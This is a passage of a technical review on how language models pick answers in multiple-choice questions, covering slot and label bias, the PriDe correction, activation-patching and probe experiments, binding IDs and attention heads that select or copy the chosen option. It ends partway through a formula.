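Zheng and colleagues studied 20 language models on three benchmarks and attributed the models' bias mainly to the answer letters. They argue that a model gives certain letters extra probability regardless of the options' content. They also found a bias toward certain slots, but it was less regular and varied with the model and task.

Their correction, PriDe, estimates the extra probability and divides it out. It assumes that the probability of each letter is a product of two parts:

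$$P(i \mid \text{order}) \propto \rho_i \cdot m(c_i)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the model's prior for letter $i$, and $m(c_i)$ is its preference for the content now beside that letter. PriDe estimates $\rho$ on a small sample of questions by rotating the contents so that each appears beside every letter once. For each letter, it takes the geometric mean of the probability over the rotations. The same product of $m$ values enters each letter's mean, so normalising the means cancels it and leaves $\rho$. PriDe averages this estimate over the sample and divides the letter probabilities of all the remaining questions by it, which requires no extra runs or knowledge of the correct answers.

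Suppose a question has two options, heat and light. The model favors heat over light by 0.6 to 0.4, and the letter A over the letter B by 0.7 to 0.3.

| Order | P(A) | P(B) | Model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heat at A, light at B | 0.78 | 0.22 | heat |
| light at A, heat at B | 0.61 | 0.39 | light |

The geometric means are 0.69 for A and 0.29 for B, which normalise to a letter prior of 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the second row by the prior gives 0.61/0.7 = 0.87 for light and 0.39/0.3 = 1.30 for heat. The corrected answer is heat in both orders, with the original probability of 0.6.

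PriDe reorders the option contents but keeps the letters in place, so its "letter prior" includes any constant preference for the slot. A model that favours whatever comes first would get a high $\rho$ for A, and the correction would work just as well. PriDe's success is therefore not evidence that the bias lies in the letters rather than the slots. Zheng and colleagues' evidence for label bias has to come from their other experiments, in which they changed the letters themselves.

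If the model fitted the product exactly and PriDe had the right prior for each question, the answers would agree in every order, barring ties. In practice, PriDe barely changes how often they disagree. On benchmarks with at least three options, Ok and colleagues found that it stopped the answers to 3.5% of questions from flipping and made the answers to 2.7% start. The share of flipping answers that landed on the letter favoured by the prior fell from 34.9% to 22.8%. Accuracy also depended less on the letter of the correct option, with the gap between the best and worst letters shrinking from 16.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

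So PriDe removes a shared bias towards certain letters but leaves most of the order dependence. One reason may be that the prior it divides out is an average over questions, and an individual question may have a different prior. Huang and colleagues' shuffles suggest another reason, which is that the arrangement of the other options also affects the answer, and the product above has no term for it. Ok and colleagues did not separate these causes from errors in estimating the prior. This kind of correction can even increase flips. When Teng and colleagues added a similar correction to an average over rotations, the share of answers that changed under a shuffle rose from 2.3% to 4.3% for Gemma and from 3.0% to 6.3% for Qwen.

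Correcting the outputs may spread the answers more evenly over the letters, but an answer probe still has to predict answers that change with the order of the options.

### Evidence for slots and for content

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* describes the bias as depending first on position and second on the symbols, the opposite of Zheng and colleagues' conclusion. It used 400 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges and showed only the four options for each. To test whether the bias belonged to particular letters, the study replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic ones and then with digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic and 9.0% with digits. The rate for the last option changed more, from 41.5% with Latin letters to 47.7% with Cyrillic and 31.0% with digits.

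All three label sets run in their usual order, however, so the first slot always has the first label. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that avoids the first label, whether that is A or 1, from one that avoids the first slot. It does show that the avoidance isn't tied to the token "A". Scrambling the letters within the list, as Teng and colleagues did, tests a different form of label bias.

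Hiding the question also leaves the model little to go on besides the options, so biases can affect its answers more. With the right answer placed in each slot in turn, Sonnet picked the last slot 45.0% of the time and the first only 7.7%. It was right 12.2% of the time when the answer was first and 65.0% when it was last. An answer probe for a model like that would have a majority baseline of 45%, not 25%. GPT-5.6 picked the four slots almost equally often on the same questions, so the size of the bias varies greatly even among strong models.

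Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers*, measured how often models chose the same content and how often they chose the same letter when the options in questions about videos were reordered. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, with each question's options in ten orders. For each question, Zhu and colleagues computed the share of orders in which the model picked its most frequent content, much like Robinson and colleagues' agreement score, and the share in which it picked its most frequent letter. The averages were 0.81 for content and 0.46 for letters.

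The measured letter figure of 0.46 is close to the roughly 0.42 expected by chance from a model that always picks the same content from four options. In ten random orders, that content will land on some letters more often than others, so the most frequent letter's average share is well above one in four. In these experiments, the answer mostly followed the text, with a real but smaller lean towards certain letters.

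The letters always ran in order, so "letter" here again means letter and slot together. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate them by removing the labels and matching the model's written answer to an option. Flips fell only from 53.0% to 49.0%, which suggests that the slots matter more than the letters. But this test had just 100 questions, so the four-point drop could be noise, and it also changed how the model had to answer. Removing the video had a much larger effect. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models, went from 50.3% flips to 79.9% when it had only the text of the question and options.

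### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Task | What changed | Larger influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20 language models, 2023 | three text benchmarks | contents; letters | label over slot |
| Teng and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3-8B | sorting and selection, 2–20 options | labels and slots separately | slot over label |
| *Gated Against One Model* | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nova Pro | legal options without the question | set of symbols | slot over symbol |
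| Zhu and colleagues | three open video models | questions about videos | contents under fixed letters | content over letter |

The video result doesn't contradict the others, since a model can follow content most of the time and still have either bias on close questions. The other studies disagree about whether slots or labels have more effect. Zheng and colleagues' models are about three years older than Teng and colleagues', and symbol binding varied widely among earlier models, so label bias may have become less important. The tasks also differ, and Zheng and colleagues found that slot bias depends on the task. Teng and colleagues' measurements are the most relevant for a recent open model with a visible question. Slots had more effect in those measurements, but not by a large margin. Moving slots changed 1.3 times as many answers as moving labels for Gemma, and 1.6 times as many for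 Qwen.

Flip rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because an answer has more chances to change when more orders are tested. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the flip rate was 25.3% on average for any two of the ten orders, 42.4% for four and 54.0% for all ten. Teng and colleagues' 20.0% for Qwen comes from one pair of orders. On a subset of Ok and colleagues' models and benchmarks, the average flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all 24 orders.

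Commercial models can vary their answers at random, which can be mistaken for an effect of option order. Ok and colleagues asked three of them for one-letter answers to 535 general-knowledge questions in four orders, and repeated one of the orders. For two of the models, changing the order altered the answer about as often as repeating the question did. GPT-6 Luna changed 16.8% of its answers on a repeat and 21.0% under a new order, so most of the changes under the new order could have been random. Huang and colleagues had the same model choose between options through its interface. It answered repeated requests identically, but one shuffle changed 13.2% of its answers. The two teams used different questions and read the answers in different ways, so an experimenter needs to measure random variation in the same setup as the probe.

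## Patching experiments at the last token of the prompt

Slots and labels both change models' answers, but counting changed answers can't show where in the network each has its effect. A model might first select "the second option" and convert it to a letter a few layers later, or it might select the letter directly. Wiegreffe and colleagues investigated this by patching the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, one layer at a time.

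### The colour-copying task and its twelve prompts

A typical question in their colour-copying task is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the options yellow, grey, blue and pink. The wrong colours are drawn at random from the ten in the dataset. Three solved examples come before each question, which leaves 105 questions for testing.

Each question has twelve versions, which combine four slots for the right colour with three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X). The solved examples use the same labels as the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues made the same twelve versions of 1,000 questions from HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best continuation of a sentence, and 1,000 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They then chose the best model from each of three families: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct (32 layers), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5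 1.5B (28 layers).

A patch needs two versions of one question that the model answers correctly with different symbols. Suppose yellow is second in the source prompt and first in the target prompt, so the right answers are B and A. The patch copies the last token's vector after a given layer from the source run into the target run. The vectors at all other tokens come from the target prompt, so the remaining layers, which run as usual, can still use the target's options and labels. The experimenter records the scores of the answer symbols and repeats the patch at every layer.

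Wiegreffe and colleagues also used *vocabulary projection*, often called the logit lens, which leaves the model's run unchanged. It takes the last token's vector after layer $\ell$, written $h_{\ell,T}$, and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_{\ell,T})$$

Here LN is the model's normalisation step and $W_U$ is its output matrix. The result is roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. But a layer can hold the answer in a form that $W_U$ does not convert into a letter, so low scores for every letter in an early layer are weak evidence that the model hasn't chosen yet.

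### Layers 24 and 29 in Olmo

The results are clearest for Olmo. When the correct colour changes slots and the labels stay A to D, copying the vector from any layer before 24 does not change the model's answer. Copying it from layer 24 changes the answer to the source prompt's answer, and later layers do not undo the change.

Patching at earlier layers has no effect because the patch replaces only the last token's vector. If that vector doesn't yet contain the choice, layer 24 then gets the choice from the options, which are still those of the target prompt. Patching the parts of layer 24 separately showed that the effect comes from a single attention head. Layer 24 has the same role on HellaSwag, although layers 22 and 23 already have a small effect there.

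In the projections, the right letter's score rises most at layers 26 and 29, so the choice affects the output at least two layers before it shows up clearly as a letter. At layer 29 the MLP raises the scores of all four letters about equally. The right letter's score rises above the other three because of attention at layers 26, 27 and 29.

In another patch, the source prompt labels the options with letters and the target prompt labels them with numbers, but the right colour is in the same slot in both. The right answer might be A in one and 1 in the other. This time the key layer is 29. In a footnote, Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that layer 24 encodes the position of the answer and layer 29 encodes the token at that position.

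### How far the two patches support this reading

Suppose the vector after layer 24 holds only a slot, or only a label. The two patches should then give these results:

| Source answer | Target answer | If layer 24 holds a slot | If it holds a label | Result for Olmo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B (second) | A (first) | B | B | B from layer 24 |
| A (first) | 1 (first) | 1 | A | A from layer 29 |

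The first row can't separate slot from label, and neither can any other patch between prompts in the standard format. The first row does rule out a vector that holds only the content, because "yellow" is the right text in both prompts, so copying it would leave the answer at A.

The second row is the main evidence for a slot. If the label had been ready for output at layer 24, the model should have answered A from that layer on.

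A label could still be involved in two ways. One arises because the target prompt contains no A. If the copied vector makes later attention heads look for the label A, they will find no match in a list labelled 1 to 4. A's score would not rise, just as it would not if the vector held a slot. The score of the label 1 distinguishes these cases. Between layers 24 and 28, it should stay steady if the vector holds a slot and fall if the heads are looking for a missing letter.

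The other problem is that A to D and 1 to 4 both run in their usual order. A vector that encoded "the first symbol of its series" would fit A and 1 equally well, so it would look like a vector that encoded the slot. Labelling the options C, D, A, B would distinguish the two and keep all four letters available in the target prompt.

Changing the label set can also have side effects. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested 48 combinations of label set and punctuation on seven models that answer questions about images. One model's accuracy differed by almost 50 percentage points between two of these combinations. Some tokenizers merge a bracket with the letter after it, so the label has no separate token for the model to attend to. Reordering the same four letters avoids most of these problems.

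### Unfamiliar letters and a late switch

When the options are labeled Q/Z/R/X, the projections in Olmo and Qwen first give noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, even though none of these letters is a label in the prompt. The models then switch abruptly to the right symbol, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. The same happens with another random set, O/E/B/P. When the labels are the numbers 1 to 4, Olmo's probabilities for A to D stay negligible at every layer.

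The patching results match the projections. When the source prompt labels its options with random letters, the model decisively favors that prompt's answer only when the patch is at layer 29 or later. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this late step could explain why some models do badly with unusual labels.

If the early letters follow the slot of the right option, with the projection favouring A when that option is first and B when it is second, the activation is in effect a code for the slot, even though the projection displays it as a letter. If the early letters don't vary with the slot, they show only that the model expects some letter from A to D at that point.

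### What a probe in the middle layers would detect

In Olmo, the choice is already present at the last token of the prompt from layer 24 to layer 28, so a four-way probe trained there on standard prompts should be accurate. The patches suggest that the probe would mostly detect the chosen option's slot, so its output should stay the same when the options are relabelled. High accuracy at these layers would show that the model had picked an option, and perhaps that it had not yet settled on a letter.

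From layer 29 on, the label is available too. A late probe could still detect the slot instead, because the slot may remain in the residual stream.

Layer numbers don't carry over from one model to another. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through Olmo and layer 29 about nine tenths, while Qwen's switch comes at about four fifths of its depth. The important layers also vary with the number of solved examples in the prompt. These experiments concern only the last token, so probes at earlier read positions may detect something else.

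### The answer pointer in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the missing kind of patch, in which both the slot and the labels change. They hypothesize that the model first computes a pointer, a number from 1 to 4 that gives the slot of the right answer, and then uses it to look up the symbol printed there. They call the pointer an *ordering ID*.

In their pink example, pink is fourth in the target prompt, with the label D, and third in the source prompt, with the label F. Copying part of a vector from source to target can now give three different results:

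| What the copied part holds | Output |
| --- | --- |
| the slot (third) | C, the target's third label |
| the label (F) | F |
| neither | D |

C is not the correct answer to either prompt. It can only come from combining the source's slot with the target's labels, so it is much stronger evidence for a slot than anything in the Olmo experiments.

Copying the whole vector works in some layers but does poorly on average, because it moves the slot and the label together. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) copies only part of it. The method learns a set of directions in the vector, swaps the component along those directions, and adjusts them until the outputs match a prediction. Mueller and colleagues trained one set to carry the pointer and another to carry the answer symbol. On the ARC-Easy science questions, these are the shares of patches that gave the predicted output:

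| Model | Pointer, average over layers | Pointer, best layer | Symbol, average over layers | Symbol, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B | 76% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 84% | 88% | 99% |

So both models represent the slot in a form that the rest of the network can use to look up a label, and in many layers the method separates the slot from the label. The averages somewhat overstate this separation because they include patches that changed only the slot, for which both hypotheses predict the same letter. For each layer, the benchmark also takes the better score from two tokens, the last one and the correct option's label, so the figures don't describe the last token alone.

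These results also don't show what an ordinary answer probe detects. DAS trains its directions specifically to move the slot, so a probe trained to predict the answer on standard prompts may learn different directions. In many layers, the same vector also contains the label, which the probe could use.

### Heads that look up the letter

An older study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), worked out how a model might do the lookup. It tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, on six MMLU subjects, and found that 45 attention heads and MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter.

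The most interesting of these, the *correct letter heads*, attend from the last token to the label of the right option and raise that letter's score. Each label comes before its option's text, and attention copies information only forward, so the label token can't contain information about that text. Information about which option is right must therefore reach these heads from somewhere else. Lieberum and colleagues traced it to other heads, the *content gatherers*, which attend from the last token to the text of the right option and copy information from it.

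An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token and copies a *value* from the tokens that match. In the correct letter heads, the query amounts to "the Nth item in the list", the keys mark each label as the first, second, third or fourth item, and the value is the letter itself. The MIB hypothesis describes the same lookup, from a slot to the symbol printed there. The heads still worked when the two prompts in a patch had different lengths, so the mark isn't simply the label's position in the token sequence.

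Lieberum and colleagues reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions. The reduced heads worked as well as the full ones when the options were labelled A to D, but recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random capital letters. Some of what the three dimensions capture therefore applies to any list, and some is specific to A, B, C and D, so these heads seem to use a mixture of slot and label.

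With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads hardly attended to the labels. Olmo does not have this problem with numbers, so the Chinchilla result may not apply to newer models.

### Binding and ordering identifiers

For the lookup to work, each label and each text needs some mark that shows which belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied such marks in a simpler setting. Their prompts state that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and then ask which city Bob lives in. They propose that the model adds the same abstract tag, a *binding ID*, to both members of a pair:

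$$\text{Alice} + b_E(0), \quad \text{France} + b_A(0), \quad \text{Bob} + b_E(1), \quad \text{Thailand} + b_A(1)$$

Here each name stands for the vector that represents it, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the tags for the person and the country in pair $k$. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's tag.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags of the two countries in LLaMA-30B while leaving everything else in place. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model paired Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. When they instead changed the apparent positions of the words, the pairings hardly changed, so a tag isn't just a record of its word's position.

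The tags seem to follow the order of the pairs. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), Dai and colleagues found a small subspace of the activations that mainly encodes order and determines which items the model pairs up. Mueller and colleagues took the name "ordering ID" from this work. The second option's text and label could both carry the tag for "second", and the model could use that tag to get from one to the other.

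Retrieval by position may be less reliable in the middle of a list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that it works well for items near the beginning or end but becomes diffuse in between, where the models also depend on other mechanisms. If this also applies to lists of four options, a slot signal would be weaker for B and C than for A and D, and a probe's overall accuracy would not show this difference.

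Feng and Steinhardt found that multiple choice is an exception to binding IDs. In an appendix, they gave Tulu-13B a movie review to classify, with two lettered options placed before the review. One prompt listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive". The other relabelled the options by swapping the letters and leaving the texts in place. They copied the activations at the last token of each option's text and the space after it from one prompt to the other. The model's answers switched almost completely to the letters of the prompt the activations came from. If those activations held only text and an order tag, copying them would have changed nothing, because the tokens, slots and contents are the same in both prompts.

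The end of each option must therefore have held that option's own label. Feng and Steinhardt call this *direct binding*. Their experiment is one of the few in this literature to change only the label, though it covers one model and two options in an unusual format.

### Decision heads that copy an option

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found attention to the ends of the options in four newer model families. They asked factual questions with four options and added a passage arguing for a wrong one. They then ran the persuasive prompt while replacing one attention head's output at the last token with its output from a neutral prompt. In each model, one or two heads mattered far more than the rest. Replacing the output of a single head in layer 17 of Llama-3 8B raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average.

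Sun and colleagues call these *decision heads*. They attend mostly to the newline that ends each option and copy information from it to the last token. Restoring only where the Llama head attended, without changing what it copied, gave 42 of the 47 points. So the persuasive passage works mainly by shifting the head's attention to another option.

The heads are not specific to persuasion. On questions that become answerable when the prompt adds a fact, the same Llama head had the largest effect of the model's 1,024 heads. In Gemma-3 12B and Qwen3 4B, the head with the largest effect was one of the decision heads from the persuasion experiment.

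Decision heads resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads, because they attend to the options' contents rather than their labels. Sun and colleagues could also control which option a head selected, using one direction in the activations at the options' final newlines that acts as a score for each option. When they strengthened it for one option at a time, Llama picked that option 56% of the time, against a baseline of 25%. Probes that score each option separately try to detect signals like this.

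A decision head copies a code for the chosen option. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each answer from A to D, roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. The clusters can't represent the text of the options, which differs from question to question. But the labels ran from A to D in order in every prompt, so a cluster could equally represent the position "second" or the label "B".

The earlier experiments give conflicting evidence on whether decision heads copy a label or a slot. In Tulu, the ends of the options held labels. In Olmo, a single head at layer 24 brings the choice to the last token, much as a decision head does, and the patch from letters to numbers suggests that it brings a slot. Relabelling Sun and colleagues' prompts would show which one their decision heads copy.

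## Probes that score each option as correct or incorrect

Sun and colleagues' decision heads copy information from the line break that ends each option, so that token is a natural place for a probe to read when it scores options one at a time. Wong and colleagues trained such probes on two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers), using the 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions like the white-object prompt. The objects whose names they removed from the colour questions came from a list in *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* (2021), which included only objects whose typical colour most annotators agreed on.

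### Principal components of the option activations

Wong and colleagues began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using targets. They plotted the activation at each label token along the first two directions. The points formed one cluster per option, and the first direction separated the first option from the other three.

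In standard prompts, these clusters could reflect either slots or labels, so the analysis was repeated with the labels permuted. Llama's clusters still mostly followed the order of the list. Qwen's clusters changed substantially, which suggests that its activations mix an option's place in the list with its letter's place in the alphabet. Llama's result is more surprising, because the residual stream at a label token starts from the vector for that letter, which makes some dependence on the letter unavoidable.

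The points also separated by correctness. Within the cluster for C, for example, their position depended on whether B was the right answer, so the model seems to carry forward information about whether the right answer has already appeared. The points for the first option may sit apart because no option comes before it. At the option texts and the line breaks after them, the points separated by whether the current option was correct.

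On a sample of 200 science questions, the separation by correctness was much fainter and visible only in some layers. But activations can encode correctness even if it isn't one of their two largest sources of variation, so Wong and colleagues then trained a probe for it.

### One set of weights for every option

The probe scores each option as $w^\top r + b$, where $r$ is the activation at the line break after the option. Wong and colleagues trained it on 90% of the ARC-Easy questions and tested it on the other 10%, keeping all four options of each question in the same split. They used cross-validation within the training questions to choose among seven strengths of penalty on large weights. They ended up using the strongest, which limits how much the probe can memorise.

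They report two measures. The AUROC here compares correct options with incorrect ones, even when they come from different questions. Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct option has the highest of the four scores. Suppose that on one question the correct option scores 2 and the others score 1, and on another the correct option scores 5 and the others score 4. Top-1 accuracy is 100%, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because the incorrect options in the second question score higher than the correct option in the first.

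Both measures were low in early layers, rose through the middle and stayed high to the end of the network.

High top-1 accuracy from this probe is better evidence about content than high accuracy from a four-way probe. If the binary probe detected only slots or labels, it would give the highest score to the same slot on every question, and would be right about 25% of the time if the right answers were spread evenly over the slots. To do much better, it has to use something about the option's text.

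### Correct options and options that match the question

The probe trained on science questions also worked on the colour task without further training. Its AUROC and top-1 accuracy were both 1.0 in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen, so it can't depend on anything specific to science. However, the right colour is the only option that repeats a colour from the question. A probe that detected only how well an option matches the earlier text would also get a perfect score.

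ARC-Easy has a similar weakness. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, sorted their science questions with two simple programs. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that contained words from both the question and the option. The other measured how strongly those words are associated, using pointwise mutual information. For a phrase $u$ from the question and a phrase $v$ from the option, this is

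$$\log \frac{P(u \text{ near } v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

where "near" means within ten words. The value is positive if the phrases turn up together more often than chance would predict. The program picks the option with the highest average over all pairs of phrases from the question and the option. Asked which property of air a barometer measures, it correctly picks "pressure", because "barometer" and "pressure" often occur together.

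On the ARC-Easy test questions, the association program gets 77.8% and the search program 74.5%. These scores are high partly because Clark and colleagues moved every question that both programs got wrong into a separate Challenge Set. The probe was trained and tested on the remaining questions, so its top-1 accuracy should be compared with about 78% rather than 25%.

The Challenge Set would be a good test of whether a probe detects correctness or word association. One of its questions asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it, with the options luster, mass, weight and hardness. "Mineral" occurs unusually often with "hardness", so a probe that detects word association should favour hardness over the correct answer, luster. An experimenter could run the frozen probe on the Challenge questions that the model answers correctly.

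Models can also sometimes pick the correct option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options, and all of them scored well above chance, with GPT-5 getting 55.7% on ARC. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced it with "gas stove", the model no longer chose the right answer. An activation at the end of the fourth option can reflect this kind of cue, but one at the end of the first can't, because the model hasn't processed the other options yet.

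The probe may also be detecting surface features, such as length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a correctness probe to choose among four complete answers written by a model. On 39 questions, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line picked a correct answer 35 times. Wong and colleagues didn't evaluate length or position biases, so their probe still needs this kind of comparison.

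*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) avoids slots and labels by putting each candidate answer in its own prompt. It finds that adding any answer to a question, right or wrong, shifts the activation in a similar way. A direction computed from questions with and without answers therefore mostly captures whether an answer is present. The paper removes this effect by comparing correct answers with incorrect ones. Wong and colleagues' probe makes the same comparison, because its negative examples are also options.

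### Moving the correctness signal between options

Next, Wong and colleagues tested whether the signal affects the model's answer. They paired each prompt with a counterfactual one in which the correct option swaps either its label or its text with another option. In the white-object prompt, swapping the labels A and C gives C white, B grey, A black, D brown. Swapping the texts gives A black, B grey, C white, D brown. Either swap changes the correct answer from A to C.

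Their patch changes only the part of the counterfactual activation that lies along the probe's direction. With $w$ scaled to length 1, it is

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{cf}} + \left(w^\top r_{\text{orig}} - w^\top r_{\text{cf}}\right) w$$

The option gets its correctness score from the original run, and the rest of its vector stays as it was. To measure the effect, they used *faithfulness*:

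$$F = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{cf}}}{\ell_{\text{orig}} - \ell_{\text{cf}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the logit (the score before the softmax) of the original answer's letter, A in this example. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored A's logit.

There are two ways to decide which original option supplies the score for which counterfactual option. Matching by content gives white's original score to white. Matching by label gives the score of the option originally labelled A to whichever option is labelled A now. Wong and colleagues patched the correct option and its swap partner, and repeated the experiment with the whole vector:

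| Part copied | Options matched by | Llama, labels swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, labels swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| correctness signal | label | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| correctness signal | content | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| whole vector | label | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| whole vector | content | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |

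In the first two rows, the signal works when matched by label but not when matched by content. Wong and colleagues therefore call it "symbol-coupled" and suggest that later attention may use it to connect the chosen option to its letter.

However, the measure would give this result even if the signal contained no information about labels. Suppose the signal is just a mark, high on the correct option and low on the others, and the model outputs the label of the option with the highest mark. This is what should happen when the labels A and C have been swapped:

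| Option in the counterfactual prompt | Mark before patching | After matching by content | After matching by label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C white | high | high | low |
| A black | low | low | high |
| **Model's answer** | C | C | A |

Matching by content replaces a high mark with another high mark and a low mark with another low mark, so nothing changes and faithfulness is 0. Matching by label marks black as correct, and because black now has the letter A, A's logit rises. The same happens when the texts are swapped instead.

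The failure under content matching is evidence that the signal doesn't include the option's label. If white's signal had included its original letter, copying it to white under the new label should have raised the logit of A. But copying the signal had almost no effect in either model when the labels were swapped.

A better test would put the high mark on an option that has the same letter in both prompts, such as grey (B). B's logit should then rise if the signal only marks an option, but A's should rise if the signal carries the original letter.

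Llama's figure of −0.281 doesn't fit a signal that marks only correctness, since such a signal would be the same in every position. Llama's signal probably also depends on the option's position or on the options before it. That would fit the principal-component plots, which show faint traces of earlier correct answers.

### Copying the whole vector

The clearest evidence about labels comes from copying the whole vector between two prompts whose labels are swapped, with the options matched by content. Each patched option has the same text and slot in both prompts, so any difference between its two vectors must come from the labels. The patch restored A's logit completely in Llama (1.02) and by about three quarters in Qwen (0.760). The line break must therefore hold the option's own label, or something computed from it, mostly outside the probe's direction. Feng and Steinhardt found the same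 in Tulu-13B with two options.

The models differ most when the texts are swapped and the options are matched by label. In Qwen, copying the whole vector works much better than copying the signal alone (0.910 against 0.380). In Llama it works much worse (0.178 against 0.747). The whole vector includes the signal, so something else in Llama's vector must be counteracting it. Wong and colleagues suggest that the copied vector conflicts with the surrounding text, since the line break after "black" now holds an activation computed after "white". It is unclear why this would harm Llama and not Qwen.

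### Correct-answer features in Claude

A mark without a letter can still determine which letter the model outputs if an attention head uses the mark to find the option and then copies the label stored there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe such a mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They asked the model when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Using sparse autoencoders, they found "correct answer" features active on that option's tokens. Some attention heads at the end of the prompt attended to option B because of these features.

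To test this, they weakened the features on B's tokens and strengthened them on A's or C's, and they report that the experiments validated the mechanism. This resembles the test with grey, because the experimenters choose which option gets the mark, but the published example is a single question.

The features that mark an option as correct can also disagree with the model's choice. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the same model 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, but the correct-answer features were still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases. So on at least about 45% of the questions, the features were stronger on the right option while the model chose the wrong one.

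Wong and colleagues describe the binary probe's target in one place as the correct option and in another as the option the model will select. When these differ, only a probe that predicts the selected option is an answer probe.

### Prompts that put the options first

If models answer by marking the correct option as they read it, they should have trouble when the question comes after the options, because the activations at the end of an option can't depend on a question the model hasn't read yet. A post on the forum LessWrong, *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, uses such prompts to argue that correct-answer features can't be the main mechanism. The same problem can arise when the question comes first. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model can't mark the first option until it has read the second.

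The post tested Llama models on four kinds of question and kept three combinations of model and question type with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. One was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy, which got 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The others were a 3B model on vocabulary questions and another on finding a given word among the options. Following Lieberum and colleagues, the post listed the attention heads that together contributed 80% of the direct effect on the correct letter for each combination and order. The lists were nearly identical across the two orders, and the top heads ranked the same. The post concludes that the models probably use a similar mechanism in both orders, which can't be correct-answer features.

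The first part of the argument is sound, because a mark at the end of each option can't explain how a model answers when the options come first. The evidence from attention heads is weaker. A head's direct effect is what its output adds straight to the letter's logit, leaving out any effect through later parts of the network. The heads that output the letter could be the same in both orders even if different earlier heads selected the option. In Chinchilla, head 18 in layer 24 had by far the largest total effect among the heads that Lieberum and colleagues patched, but it worked mainly by supplying information to the correct letter heads, so a ranking by direct effect greatly understates its importance. The post acknowledges that the feature might work through indirect effects or through the same heads, and that it might help in particular cases. It also notes that the experiments cover only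 the Llama 3 family.

Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders also selects combinations in which the model can answer without a mark. The post describes the loss of accuracy with the options first as small, but its results include some large drops. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one kind of question, and the 70B Instruct model fell from 80.8% to 44.4% on another. In one case accuracy rose, from 41.8% to 74.8% for the 8B Instruct model. Large drops would be expected if correct-answer features helped when the question came first, although an unfamiliar prompt format could also cause them.

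In Wong and colleagues' patching experiments, changing one direction at two line breaks moved the original letter's logit at least three quarters of the way back in Llama and about two fifths of the way in Qwen. The mark therefore contributes substantially to the answer on ordinary prompts, but the models must have some other way to answer when the options come first.

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, describe heads that could work in both orders. They scored each option $i$ by multiplying a head's query at the last token by its key at the line break after the option:

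$$S(i) = q_{\text{last}}^\top k_i$$

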